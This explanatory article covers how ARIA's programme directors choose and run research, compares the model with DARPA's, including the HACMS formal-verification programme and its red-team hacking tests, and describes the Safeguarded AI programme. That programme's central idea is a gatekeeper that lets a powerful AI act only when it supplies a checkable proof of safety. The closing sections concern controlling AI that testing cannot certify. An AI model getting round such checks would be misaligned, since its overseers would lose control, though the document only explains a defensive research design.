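# ARIA's programme directors and opportunity spaces, and how they shaped Safeguarded AI

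## How a programme director's idea becomes funded research

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds research its staff judge too speculative, or too scattered across disciplines, for other funders. Parliament created it through the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022, and it began work in January 2023. It hires scientists and engineers for fixed terms as programme directors, lets each choose a field and a goal, and gives them tens of millions of pounds to spend on other people's research. It runs no laboratories itself. ARIA was inspired by DARPA, the American defence research agency.

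The Act gives ARIA unusual room to fail. It says the agency "may give particular weight" to research that could bring significant benefits but "carries a high risk of failure", a clause quoted in ARIA's *Annual Report + Accounts 2025—26* (2026). In the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2024), Matt Clifford, the venture capitalist who chaired ARIA until this autumn, accepted that all but one of the first programmes might miss their objectives. The board's standard was that the success of any one programme should justify the agency's existence, even if all the others failed. ARIA accepts high risk only in its science, and aims to be as cautious as any other public body about fraud, safety and legal compliance.

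Ministers appoint the chair and non-executive board members and supply the money, but they do not pick the research. ARIA made its case for funding in a single business case and has since drawn cash as it needs it. In the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), the MP Kit Malthouse pressed ARIA on what it had to explain each time it called for money. Clifford and Ilan Gur, ARIA's first chief executive, answered that finance staff on both sides discussed the requests and nobody reopened the choice of programmes. The board also stays out of those choices. Parliament exempted ARIA from freedom of information law, though Gur's policy was to publish most of what the agency did.

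The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) set out in July how the government would break up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had sponsored ARIA. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade now sponsors the agency. Within weeks, the new department had to deal with a conflict of interest, because Clifford was taking a role at the AI company Anthropic. Officials agreed safeguards with him in August, the news became public on 2 September, and four days later he decided to resign. The science minister, Chris McDonald (2026), let him stay until 6 November on the condition that ARIA and Anthropic form no new partnership before then. Ministers therefore still have some control over who governs ARIA, though not over what it funds.

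### Hiring the director

ARIA recruits programme directors in cohorts, about every two years, for terms of three to five years. Gur told MPs in September 2025 that ARIA looks for technical depth, an adaptive mindset and independence of thought, and that candidates need not be experts in the field they end up running. For example, Jacques Carolan used to build quantum computers and now runs ARIA's work on devices that interact with the brain, and two medical physicists lead the programme on forecasting climate tipping points.

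About three-quarters of the first cohort came from mainly academic backgrounds. For the second, which arrived in April 2025, ARIA deliberately sought people from industry and start-ups. Gur assumed that each newcomer would come with a strong idea for a programme, and told them to produce at least one other before engaging with it. The other idea had to come from "discovery", ARIA's word for the stage at which a director tests ideas on the research community. The rule is a modest safeguard against a real weakness of the model, which is that people hired for their convictions have good reason to confirm them. Directors do sometimes change their minds. Jenny Read, a vision scientist from Newcastle in the first cohort, came in thinking that vision science could help robotics and finished the process convinced that the problem to work on was hardware.

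Gur gave the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee two reasons for the fixed terms. Directors with no long-term career at ARIA have no boss to please, and the assumptions behind a programme at the frontier may be out of date three years later. He conceded that knowledge can leave with a director and that a newcomer taking over an area may disrupt it. Malthouse asked what would stop a director from joining an organisation to which they had just given £10m. Gur replied that conflict-of-interest rules covered directors in post, but that ARIA was still drafting its policy on departures. He did not expect the first directors to leave for at least another 18 months.

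A third cohort will start in May 2027. Kathleen Fisher, a former DARPA programme manager who succeeded Gur in February 2026, told candidates they did not need a fully formed plan, only the imagination and judgement to see which bets could be transformational. ARIA closed applications on 28 September, and finalists will attend in person on 10 December.

### From a field to a programme

New directors define an opportunity space, a field broad enough to hold several programmes, before they design one. ARIA (2023) set three tests for these spaces. The field must be important if true, meaning that it could lead to a significant new capability for society. It must be under-explored relative to its potential impact. It must also be ripe, meaning that new talent, perspectives or resources could change what is possible.

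ARIA illustrated the tests with robotics. The proportion of people aged 65 and over will triple between 2000 and 2100, and physically demanding jobs will be hard to fill. Better sensing and computing were improving robots' brains, but their bodies still needed work. Progress in AI, control, materials and manufacturing had also let engineers attempt designs that they previously could not.

None of these tests is quantitative, and a persuasive director could probably make many fields pass them. Gur offered the Lords a rough gauge for the programmes that follow, based on how experts react to them. If the experts all find a new programme brilliant, someone is probably doing it already, and if they all find it ill-conceived, it is probably a bad idea. ARIA wants programmes that half the experts are enthusiastic about and half consider a total waste. This is a sensible way to avoid duplicating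 other funders, but it doesn't help tell good divisive ideas from bad ones, so ARIA relies on the director for that.

Directors publish their argument for the space, and later for the programme, and anyone can respond through an online form. They also hold workshops. Angie Burnett, a plant physiologist, brought together about 65 synthetic biologists and plant scientists for her programme on programmable plants. When Gur asked for a show of hands, the vast majority had known fewer than five of the others beforehand. Nicole Wheeler, from the second cohort, rehearsed for her workshop by arguing with 20 or 30 AI agents that stood in for experts. Feedback can change a plan substantially. The director of the climate-cooling programme, by far ARIA's most controversial, revised the plan several times, adding explicit limits on what applicants could propose and an oversight committee of international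 experts.

The result is a programme thesis, a much narrower document with a specific target. The director then asks ARIA's executives for a budget and the authority to launch. Baroness Willis, a professor of biodiversity, wanted to know who "kicks the tyres" at this point, and Gur answered with the four questions that ARIA puts to every programme:

1. Is it worth shooting for? If the programme met its objectives, would there be a reasonable chance of a transformative result?
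2. Is it different from what others fund already, and from the way they fund it?
3. Is it defined clearly enough that researchers know what ARIA wants and can trust it not to shift arbitrarily?
4. Has the director designed it responsibly, with regulation, governance and ethics in mind?

Willis asked the second question about Burnett's programme, pointing out that the Gates Foundation had already spent heavily on C4 rice, a project to make rice photosynthesise more efficiently. Gur replied that Burnett had gone through several versions and settled on something most of the field considered far out, a synthetic organelle (a working compartment inside the plant cell) that a plant could maintain and researchers could transfer.

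The list has no question about how likely the programme is to work. The first question is about what would follow if it succeeded. This is deliberate, given the Act, but it means that the approval stage tests for ambition, novelty and clarity, and leaves feasibility largely to the director's judgement and to what happens after funding begins. Executives do sometimes refuse programmes. Gur told MPs that of six or seven nearing approval, he expected at least one to fall short on the first attempt. Still, in its latest annual report ARIA added "programme selection and challenge" to its top strategic risks and said it had reviewed its minimum standards for approval, which suggests that the executives were not fully satisfied with how rigorously they had been challenging proposals.

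### Awards and contracts

Once a programme has its budget, the director issues funding calls and researchers apply. External reviewers assess the proposals and advise the director, who selects which to fund, and the chief executive approves the awards. Gur told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee about panels in which a reviewer asked how ARIA could turn down the best person in the field, while the director preferred a postdoctoral researcher whose idea was closer to the programme's thesis. Directors look for proposals that advance their plan, so an applicant with a strong record but a different theory of the problem should expect to lose.

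ARIA has avoided giving anyone outside this chain a veto. The climate-cooling committee could see all the project information, reviewed every proposal recommended for funding, and could voice concerns publicly without permission, but it could not stop a project. Gur argued that a committee with the power to decide would have to be conservative and settle on the lowest common denominator. The same reasoning applies to the board's ethics committee, which reviews and recommends.

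ARIA calls the people it funds creators. They may work in universities, companies, charities or on their own, and by default they apply from the institution where they will do the research. In 2025–26 universities received 38.3% of new research funding by value, not-for-profit organisations 28.5% and companies 21.4%. Creators' institutions keep the intellectual property. If someone later licenses it to an organisation outside the UK, an additional royalty comes back to the UK. Gur also told the Lords that ARIA pays 100% of the research cost and asks for no matching money, partly because a co-funder's willingness to pay would suggest the work was already somebody's priority. Some universities hesitated over the unfamiliar terms at first, but 32 had signed them by November 2024.

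ARIA funds research through programmes and opportunity seeds. In April 2025, its *Funding opportunities* page listed programme budgets of £50m to £80m each, spread over a portfolio of projects that the director manages together. An opportunity seed is a grant of up to £500,000 to a single team, for an idea inside the opportunity space but outside its programmes. Seeds let the director hedge at low cost, because one of them may lead to the next programme if the thesis turns out to be wrong.

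By the end of March 2026 ARIA had approved 15 programmes, with Safeguarded AI among the earliest, and was supporting more than 200 creator teams. Its active research agreements totalled £514.1m. It spent £128.5m on research that year, up from £16.5m the year before, so it had yet to pay out most of the money it had promised. ARIA employed 86 staff to manage this work. Gur had told MPs that if he and the 16 directors at the time sat around a table, someone there would know exactly why ARIA had made any given grant. This was one of his better arguments for the model, but it will be harder to sustain as ARIA grows.

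### Stopping and redirecting

Every quarter, the directors ask their teams whether each project is still on track to contribute to the programme and whether the team is working as intensely as expected. Each project gets a red, amber or green rating. Gur said that ARIA celebrates the reds, because a red means someone has learned something and can act on it. The director may then have what he called a hard conversation, which can lead to a change of direction or the end of the project.

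Because ARIA can stop work at short notice, it cannot promise to spend its whole budget. In 2025–26 it spent £152.3m of an authorised £183.9m, and it presents this flexibility as a way of securing value for money. It introduced annual reviews of whole programmes that year, but it also listed overly passive management of the portfolio as a new strategic risk, so the executives evidently do not think the quarterly ratings are enough.

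The first programme to launch was Scaling Compute. Its director, Suraj Bramhavar, is an electrical engineer who had previously done a start-up, and his aim is AI hardware at a thousandth of today's cost and energy use. He arrived at this target by talking to AI companies and to the firms that run the largest data centres. He concluded that an improvement of that size would be enough to make the industry reconsider its supply chains and investments. It was also so far beyond what those companies were attempting that they were unlikely to achieve it without ARIA. He could therefore use the same target to answer the first two approval questions.

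The thousandfold target works less well as a rule for stopping projects. Baroness Brown, who chaired the Lords committee, asked what would happen to a project that seemed likely to achieve only a hundredfold gain. Gur said Bramhavar would return to the original reasoning. If only a thousandfold gain would change investors' minds and the project had no path to one, he would probably end or redirect it. But Clifford said that while ARIA would recognise clear dead ends, it probably would not know during its funding period whether an approach would improve on today's performance by ten, a hundred or a thousand times.

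Later events fit Clifford's account better. Within six months Bramhavar told colleagues that, on closer view, two of the projects he had funded were not what he had thought. By September 2025 ARIA had moved to shut them down in discussion with the teams. Gur said the director's closer look at the work prompted this, and did not mention a missed milestone. That supports hiring directors with the expertise to notice such problems, but a decision made this way is hard for an outsider to audit.

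In February 2026, ARIA used its discretion to expand a programme instead, announcing £50m for the Scaling Inference Lab and roughly doubling its investment in Bramhavar's programme. The lab, a national testbed delivered by an organisation called CommonAI, will build complete, deployable racks of AI hardware into which start-ups can fit their own components. A new chip design is difficult to sell on laboratory results alone, and the lab is meant to help young companies show their technology in a real system. ARIA justified the expansion by citing the technical direction, partnerships and learning that came out of the first phase. As Clifford's remark would suggest, it did not base its case on measured progress towards the thousandfold goal.

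### Who benefits from British money

ARIA lets programme directors fund teams abroad if the applicant can show a benefit to the UK, either by making the programme more likely to succeed or by planning to do research in Britain. Seven foreign organisations had set up British subsidiaries by September 2025. In 2025–26, recipients in 16 countries outside the UK, including the United States, received 14.6% of new research funding by value. If that share applies to the £221m of new agreements ARIA signed that year, they received about £32m.

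The figure breaks down money by place and does not cover ownership, so it does not settle the argument. The sharpest dispute concerns activation partners, the investors, accelerators and other organisations that ARIA brings in to help turn research into companies. According to Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026), the former science minister Lord Drayson challenged Fisher at a Lords hearing on 8 September over why most of them were based in the US. He feared that they would become "acquisition partners", taking the best of ARIA's intellectual property for investors elsewhere. Fisher answered that the partners had to establish UK operations and invest all the money in the UK, and that a young company's survival mattered more than the source of its capital. She did not see a huge risk, and added that keeping such firms in Britain was not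 ARIA's responsibility alone.

One of the partners, the San Francisco venture firm Fifty Years, has supported 86 scientists and engineers through its British programme. They have started 26 companies, which together have raised more than £7.5m. ARIA pays for activities like this programme but does not put money into its partners' investment funds. Drayson, however, was asking about a later stage, when a company needs far more capital and the buyers are American.

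Drayson had raised the same point in 2024, and Clifford's answer was more radical than Fisher's. Clifford said that innovators capture only about 2% of the value they create, and that a country grows by adopting new technology, whoever owns it. Drayson told him he was not convinced. If Clifford's argument holds without qualification, it is hard to explain why ARIA asks foreign applicants for a British benefit at all, or charges a royalty when the intellectual property goes overseas. That royalty may not cover the case Drayson has in mind. Gur described it as applying when a non-UK entity licenses the intellectual property, which leaves it unclear what Britain would receive if an American buyer bought the whole company.

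## DARPA's programme managers and what ARIA changed

ARIA adapted the role of programme director from DARPA's programme manager. Its current chief executive, the computer scientist Kathleen Fisher, was a programme manager at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and later ran one of its technical offices. At DARPA she created High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme to build vehicles that hackers could not take over. HACMS later served as a precedent for Safeguarded AI. It is also a useful example of the DARPA model because it had a test that outsiders can understand.

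### HACMS

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a precise specification, instead of testing it on examples. Engineers write the specification, a mathematical statement of what the software must always or never do. They then construct a proof that the code satisfies it, and a computer usually checks the proof. For example, a drone might have to ignore commands from anyone except its operator. Even if it rejects a million forged commands in testing, an attacker may find one that the testers didn't try. A proof covers every possible command, but it holds only under its assumptions, such as how the processor behaves, and it doesn't protect against failures that the specification leaves out.

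Fisher recalled in *Serving as a DARPA PM* (2021) the conventional wisdom that such methods worked only on toy problems. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards wrote in *The HACMS program* (2017) that two existing pieces of software gave DARPA the confidence to try anyway. One was seL4, the core of an operating system. Its developers spent two person-years designing and writing about 10,000 lines of code, and another 11 person-years proving the code correct. The other was CompCert, a compiler whose author proved that it preserves the meaning of the programs it translates into machine instructions.

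HACMS aimed to move from components like these to whole vehicles. In 2011 researchers had shown that they could replace all the software in a car without touching it, and one of their four methods used a doctored song on a CD. DARPA gave the programme $80m over four and a half years, which would be a fairly typical budget for an ARIA programme.

The researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. One vehicle in each pair was an open experimental model that everyone in the programme could take apart, and the other was a proprietary vehicle open only to researchers whose organisations had ties to it. The Air Team, for instance, developed its methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing's researchers applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter big enough to carry two pilots.

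A Red Team of professional penetration testers attacked the vehicles. DARPA assumed an attacker who could not physically reach the vehicle but knew everything about it, including all its source code. The Red Team first spent six weeks on the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in every one. It connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. The programme then ran in three 18-month phases, and at the end of each the researchers had to hand over working vehicles for another attack. The Red Team also checked that the vehicles still did their jobs, since a vehicle could be made harder to hack by disabling functions it needed.

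In the first phase the Air Team rebuilt the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The team proved that the code was memory safe, which rules out a large family of common attacks. They also proved that the quadcopter would discard any malformed or unauthenticated message and eventually act on any genuine one that reached it. The Red Team spent six weeks trying to break into the rebuilt version and could not. The rebuilt version had lost a little of the original's ability to navigate by GPS.

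The second phase was more realistic, because manufacturers can rarely replace all the software on an aircraft. The Air Team added an unverified camera application, running on Linux, and used seL4 to isolate it from the critical software. This time the Red Team started with full administrator rights on the Linux side, but still could not break out. In one mid-air test, its attack from on board the quadcopter destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying. The helicopter's flight tests took place 18 months ahead of schedule, and the safety pilot noticed no difference in handling. In 2017 the Red Team attacked the helicopter in flight, with two test pilots aboard, and failed again.

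These are strong results, but Fisher is the main source for them, and a failed six-week attack does not prove that a longer one would fail. DARPA repeated the challenge in 2021, inviting anyone at the DEF CON hacking conference to break into the quadcopter wirelessly, and nobody succeeded. Verified software still sometimes fails because its assumptions are wrong. A researcher who stress-tested compilers found bugs even in the verified compiler CompCert, in a part that nobody had verified and in its model of the hardware.

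Fisher conceived HACMS, persuaded DARPA to fund it, chose the teams and managed it for the first half of its life. That half ended midway through the second phase, so the helicopter flights came after she had handed over. By then the programme had its paired vehicles, its Red Team and its test at the end of each phase, so whoever took over could tell whether the work was succeeding without sharing her convictions.

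### Hiring, approving and stopping at DARPA

According to DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?*, applicants for the job send a CV and a preliminary programme proposal, and must be US citizens who can obtain a security clearance. They receive a two-year appointment that DARPA may extend to four. The maximum used to be longer, and Fisher gave it as six years in 2021. Managers' ID badges show the date their appointment ends.

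In Statecraft's *How to Run Good DARPA Programs*, a former manager explained that the biggest part of the interview is a practice pitch. About nine times out of ten, new managers end up running a modified version of the idea they pitched, or something else entirely. Because plans change so often, ARIA may lose little by hiring people without a fully formed one, except the chance to see how a candidate defends a specific proposal.

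Every DARPA programme has to answer eight questions that George Heilmeier, the agency's director from 1975 to 1977, devised for judging proposals. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists them, and in paraphrase they are:

1. What are you trying to do, in words free of jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new in your approach, and why should it succeed?
4. Who would care, and what would change if it worked?
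5. What are the risks?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which midterm and final "exams" will show whether it has succeeded?

The Red Team's attacks were the exams for HACMS. ARIA's four approval questions include no equivalent, but they do cover responsible design, which the catechism leaves out. DARPA handles responsible design separately. Its *Structured for innovation* says that a visiting scholar supports its managers on ethical, legal and societal questions.

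Once the manager has answers, they pitch to the Tech Council, which consists of the heads of the technical offices and the agency's leaders. The manager has thirty minutes to present and thirty to take questions. The director and deputy director make the final decision themselves. DARPA (2016) explained this as a way to avoid the lowest-common-denominator choices that committee votes can produce. Gur defended ARIA's arrangements in almost the same words.

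DARPA is also willing to overrule its reviewers. In one example it gives, an engineer claimed he could make military vehicles five times better at surviving roadside bombs. The experts advised rejecting the "crazy" idea and thought a twofold improvement was probably the limit. DARPA funded it, and survivability rose tenfold. However, DARPA chose this example itself, and it is unlikely to publicise cases in which the reviewers were right.

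DARPA decides when to stop projects using milestones that managers set before the work starts. If further results would not justify the money, it cuts the contract back to the work already done and a final report. In 2015 it ended development of the launch vehicle for ALASA, a programme to launch small satellites cheaply from an aircraft, because tests showed that the new rocket fuel was dangerously volatile and commercial launches were getting cheaper. The agency argues that turnover also helps, because new managers feel no loyalty to the programmes they inherit and are free to cut them. It also tries not to punish managers when ambitious projects fail. In 2011 it named Chris Schulz its programme manager of the year for a hypersonic glider, although both test flights had ended after about nine minutes of a planned 30.

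### What ARIA changed

DARPA has a budget of $4.322bn for the 2026 financial year, and the president has requested $5.039bn for 2027. ARIA is far smaller and has no military mission, which explains several of the differences below.

| | DARPA | ARIA |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $4.322bn (2026) | £183.9m authorised (2025–26) |
| Managers or directors | About 100 | 16 in September 2025 |
| Term | Two years, extendable to four | Three to five years |
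| Recruitment | US citizens only | International |
| Choice of field | Must serve national security | Any field that is important, under-explored and ripe |
| Published case for the programme | A call for proposals, after approval | A thesis open to comment, before approval |
| Main customer | US armed forces | None |
| Route to use | Military services and companies | Start-ups, investors, industry and other funders |
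| Freedom of information law | Applies | Does not apply |

DARPA's budget is more than 15 times ARIA's, but DARPA has about six times as many managers, so its budget per manager is closer to three times ARIA's. The number of programmes per manager is a more important difference. DARPA's *Our Research* put the total at roughly 250 programmes for about 100 managers, or two or three each. ARIA has about one per director, so both the director and the agency depend more on a single thesis.

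Gur gave his account of the differences to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in September 2025. He had worked closely with DARPA and helped to set up ARPA-E, an American energy agency built on the same model. He mostly emphasised ARIA's broad mission, which he thought helped to attract talent. He gave the example of Nathan Wolfe, a virologist who moved from Stanford to work on engineering how living things use energy. Wolfe had told ARIA that he couldn't think of another agency that would let him shape such a vision.

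Gur also valued the chance to start afresh. He said DARPA developed when big companies did the best research, whereas ARIA could plan with AI and entrepreneurship in mind. Later in the hearing, he admitted that ARIA had not been able to build AI into its own way of working when it started.

The drawback of a broad mission is that nobody in particular is waiting for the results. DARPA's managers have the military, which does more than buy the finished product. Jeff Rogers, for example, was developing a sensor to measure the blast waves that cause brain injuries, and took the idea to special forces at Fort Bragg. They told him they would never wear it. They were willing to wear a small bubble sensor, and US forces in the field soon had 10,000 of them. HACMS used its third phase to try its methods on military robots, trucks and satellites. Its managers hoped that the armed forces would start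 to demand proofs of correctness in their contracts, and that suppliers would then use the same skills on civilian products such as pacemakers.

One DARPA manager estimated that a new technology could take five or ten years to reach use, even with a customer close at hand. ARIA has to find users for each programme. It relies partly on its activation partners, and it wrote in its latest annual report that it was creating the post of chief translation officer to get breakthroughs into use. Clifford told MPs that ARIA has failed if nobody else wants to take up a programme's work after three to five years. That is a reasonable test, but it applies only after ARIA has spent the money, and investors can be enthusiastic about a technology that its eventual users would reject.

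### How far DARPA's record supports the model

The argument for giving managers this much discretion rests heavily on DARPA's history. *The DARPA Model* lists the features that earlier researchers had identified, including high-risk projects with high potential payoffs, managers who make funding decisions, small early grants to test ideas and a willingness to end projects that do not perform. This list of a successful agency's features can't show how much the managers' discretion contributed to its success, because nobody ran the same projects without it. People also tend to study the programmes that became famous, such as the forerunner of the internet, and those may not be typical.

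Stefanie Tompkins, then director of one of DARPA's offices, said that about 30% of new hires turned out to be "amazing" and that nobody could know in advance which ones. This was one official's impression, but if it is roughly right and ARIA hires equally well, DARPA would have about 30 outstanding managers at a time and ARIA about five. With so few, ARIA's results will depend much more on luck than DARPA's, so neither a disappointing first decade nor one great success would show whether the model was right for Britain.

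The evidence will also take years to arrive. Gur told MPs that DARPA had funded mRNA technology for several years before the first evidence that it could be useful in immunology, and that it became valuable only in the pandemic, about a decade after the funding began. If ARIA's programmes take as long, their worth will not be clear until the 2030s.

### Checks on an ARIA director

ARIA has no customer to object to a programme once its executives have approved it, so oversight depends heavily on what outsiders can see and what they can do about it. The hardest case so far has been Exploring Climate Cooling, which funds research related to geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Its committee of outside experts can publish any concern but cannot halt a project.

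Allison Gardner MP questioned this arrangement at the Commons hearing, and Gur defended it with his usual argument against making decisions by committee. Gardner said people in AI ethics favour a "go, no-go" point at which someone decides whether work may proceed. She accepted that Gur had explained why ARIA had none, and moved on.

She could have pressed harder. Gur's reasoning is persuasive when the risk is that an experiment fails and wastes money, but less so when the risk falls on people outside the programme. ARIA could let a committee veto work that might physically harm the public while giving it no say over scientific ambition, and it is hard to see why that narrower power would make the research timid. Currently, the committee advises the chief executive on which proposals to fund, and the chief executive can reject its advice.

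ARIA has answered public concern about the programme mainly by publishing more. Gur told MPs that many critics did not seem to have read about what ARIA was doing, so it put a long list of questions and answers online, along with the proposals and contracts. But even Gardner said at the hearing that the geoengineering project "had to be brought down", and ARIA added a correction to the transcript saying it had closed none of the programme's projects.

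This openness is voluntary. The committee's chair, Dame Chi Onwurah, pointed out that freedom of information law covers DARPA and asked why it should not cover ARIA. Clifford answered that an agency of ARIA's size needed to keep its administrative burden low. He preferred an exempt ARIA that published a great deal to one that was subject to the law and much less transparent. But ARIA could comply with the law and still publish a great deal. The law would also let outsiders request information that ARIA does not always volunteer, such as why the executives turned down a programme or why a director ended a project.

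MPs had more success over Clifford's own position. His new job at Anthropic was managing director of international affairs, dealing with governments outside North America. Officials learned of it on 31 July, according to McDonald, and decided that he could remain ARIA's chair if he stayed out of decisions that might benefit the company and kept ARIA's information from it. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* (2026) reported that ARIA was already a customer of Anthropic under a commercial licence, as it was of other AI providers. Anthropic said that Clifford was not involved in those dealings, which ARIA's executives had handled behind an ethical wall. Nobody accused him of doing anything improper.

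Onwurah nevertheless called it a clear conflict of interest, and Clifford resigned within days of the announcement. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out, while Clifford said he did not want the job to become a distraction from ARIA's work. The department then tightened the safeguards for his last two months, requiring ARIA to report every fortnight on how it was using them. McDonald also asked officials to look at strengthening how the department itself handled conflicts.

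So public criticism quickly brought about a change that the official review had judged unnecessary. MPs could intervene because Clifford's appointment was public and anyone could see the problem with it. But no one announces a director's poor choice of project, and few MPs would recognise one. They would probably have to hear about it from ARIA, an oversight committee where one exists, or a researcher willing to criticise a funder.

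## How one director's beliefs became the Safeguarded AI programme

David "davidad" Dalrymple, a software engineer who had co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, became one of ARIA's first programme directors. He called his opportunity space Mathematics for Safe AI. It has led to one programme, Safeguarded AI, which ARIA launched in April 2024 with £59m to spend over four years. The Next Web (2024) called the programme his brainchild and said he could now put his theory into practice.

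### Three beliefs

In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, Dalrymple stated three beliefs and drew a conclusion from each:

1. Future AI systems will be powerful enough to transform civilisation or threaten it. People therefore need new technology to certify that AI acting on the physical world will bring the intended benefits without the harms.
2. These systems may exploit situations beyond human experience, so tests will not be reliable enough to certify them. Mathematical proof might be.
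3. It will eventually be possible to build mathematical models of the physical and social conditions that human flourishing depends on, in a form that people can audit. Researchers should start now.

He illustrated the second belief with the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo once played a move so inventive that it shocked professional players. Later a strong amateur, Kellin Pelrine, learned to beat Go programs even stronger than AlphaGo. These programs had looked superhuman, but a search for weaknesses showed that they failed to detect when an opponent was about to capture a ring of their stones.

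Dalrymple counted papers to show that the field was neglected. Fewer than 0.4% of papers at top AI conferences mentioned keywords related to mathematical proof or similar methods. The annual number of papers on such methods in AI rose from about three in 2018 to 30 in 2023, when AI researchers as a whole were publishing more than 5,000 a year. The count probably exaggerates the neglect, since verification researchers have their own conferences, and Dalrymple cites work from several of them. But even if he missed most of the relevant papers, the subject was still a very small part of AI research.

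The document does well on two of ARIA's three tests. The field would clearly be important if the beliefs were true, and few people worked on it. Ripeness is harder to judge. Language models had just begun to help write formal proofs, and researchers could verify some properties of networks with more than 100 million parameters. These advances support the second belief. For the third belief, Dalrymple could cite only narrow successes, such as AI that helps to control the plasma in a fusion reactor, which is far from a model of what human flourishing depends on. The word "eventually" also leaves open whether the right time to start was 2024 or decades later.

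### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple turned these beliefs into a plan in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the programme thesis, which he first published in February 2024. Developers usually test an AI model on a finite set of questions and release it if few enough of the answers are unsafe. Dalrymple objected that users will ask other questions, and will build the model into larger systems that no tester tried. He wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition. His design had four main parts:

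- **World model:** a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. AI systems help experts to write it, and people review every change.
- **Safety specification:** a limit on harm, stated in terms of the world model. In Dalrymple's example, the AI must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
- **Proposer:** a powerful AI that suggests what to do and searches for a proof that this meets the specification.
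- **Gatekeeper:** a system that checks the proof and lets the AI act only if the proof is valid. Dalrymple also used the word for the whole arrangement.

He suggested balancing a power grid as one application, and a small invented grid shows how the parts of his approach fit together. It has a gas plant, a wind farm and a battery, and every five minutes an AI decides how much gas power to generate. According to the world model, demand in the next five minutes will be at most 110 megawatts (MW) and the wind farm will supply at least 30 MW. The model doesn't specify how likely each value within those limits is, because the probabilities may be unknown. The battery can add 20 MW, but it fails to respond up to once in 20,000 times. The specification requires the chance of a shortage to stay below 1 in 10,000.

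To save fuel, the AI first proposes 55MW of gas power. In the worst case, supply would be 55 + 30 + 20 = 105MW against demand of 110MW, so no proof exists and the gatekeeper blocks the action. The AI tries again with 62MW. Supply is now at least 112MW unless the battery fails, so the chance of a shortage is at most 1 in 20,000. The gatekeeper checks this argument and lets the AI go ahead.

If the AI can't find a proof in time, a backup controller takes over. It might generate 80 MW from gas, which is wasteful but covers the worst case even without the battery. So before approving any action, the gatekeeper must also check that the plant could still reach 80 MW in time.

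Finding a proof for a real grid would be far harder than doing this sum, but checking it would still be comparatively easy. People would only have to trust a checker simple enough for them to verify, not the powerful AI that searches for the proof. ARIA put the cost of balancing Britain's grid at £7bn in 2022/23, so even a small improvement would be worth a lot.

Dalrymple's larger aim was geopolitical. He hoped to persuade the countries and companies racing to build advanced AI that they could restrict it to systems with guarantees like these without giving up too much. He modelled their choice as a game between two players. Each picks a mainstream design or a safe one, which earns only about 17% as much for the first ten years. A payoff of 1 means winning the race with a mainstream system that causes no disaster, and a disaster is worth 0. The expected payoffs to the first player are:

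| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| First player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so two players who trust each other can settle on safety. But this result assumes that a mainstream design has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, compared with 0.6% for a safe one. Dalrymple chose 50% as the least confident assumption he could make, not as an estimate from evidence. If the risk is below about a third and his other numbers are unchanged, a player gains by betraying a rival who chooses safety. Someone who thinks disaster is unlikely would find this part of his case much weaker.

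### Turning the thesis into an organisation

Dalrymple divided the programme into three technical areas (TAs), and gave each a common doubt to disprove. ARIA renumbered the areas in May 2026, but the original ones were:

| Original area | Doubt | What the area had to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| TA1, scaffolding | Nobody can formally specify what "safe" means in the real world | A language and software for writing models and specifications and checking proofs |
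| TA2, machine learning | AI that provably meets a specification could not compete | AI that helps to write models, and a controller that beats uncertified ones in simulation |
| TA3, applications | Nobody would use it | A real deployment by an organisation |

TA1 came first. Its call for theory projects, advertised by Innovate UK Business Connect, offered up to £3.5m for the first year, with 10 to 16 awards expected. ARIA lists 22 projects, many of them in category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how structures fit together. Together, the teams were to write a single, dissertation-length definition of the programme's languages.

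Starting with theory reflected Dalrymple's view of what was difficult. In 2023 he had published *A list of core AI safety problems* online, and a reader replied that checking such large models would be infeasible even in principle. Dalrymple disagreed, but accepted that existing methods would not scale well. He thought the hard part was finding a framework for building world models from smaller pieces, and wanted to work on that first.

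TA2 was the riskiest part of the plan. ARIA intended to give £18m, about 30% of the programme's budget, to a single organisation. If the research succeeded, it would produce AI that reliably met any specification, including a malicious one. TA1's work was open source by default, but TA2's researchers would work in secret. In April 2025 ARIA set out what it required of the organisation:

- It had to be a non-profit in the UK and do most of the work there.
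- It needed a diverse board whose sole mission was to ensure that its technology served humanity.
- It needed world-class cybersecurity and a careful process for deciding what to release.
- It had to raise at least £3.6m from other funders.

Companies and universities could not host the work themselves, though they could set up a separate non-profit with its own board. ARIA offered up to five teams a total of £1m to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and reserved the right to fund none of the proposals. These were demanding conditions for a new organisation that also had to recruit top machine-learning researchers. Dalrymple had written in the thesis that he did not know whether TA2 would attract strong enough people. ARIA later cancelled TA2 without awarding the £18m.

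Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal, joined as the programme's scientific director. ARIA said that he and Dalrymple would support the new organisation, and teams preparing proposals could meet both. Bengio brought expertise and prestige, but he was hardly an outside check on the idea, because he had written a paper defending the general approach with Dalrymple and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist.

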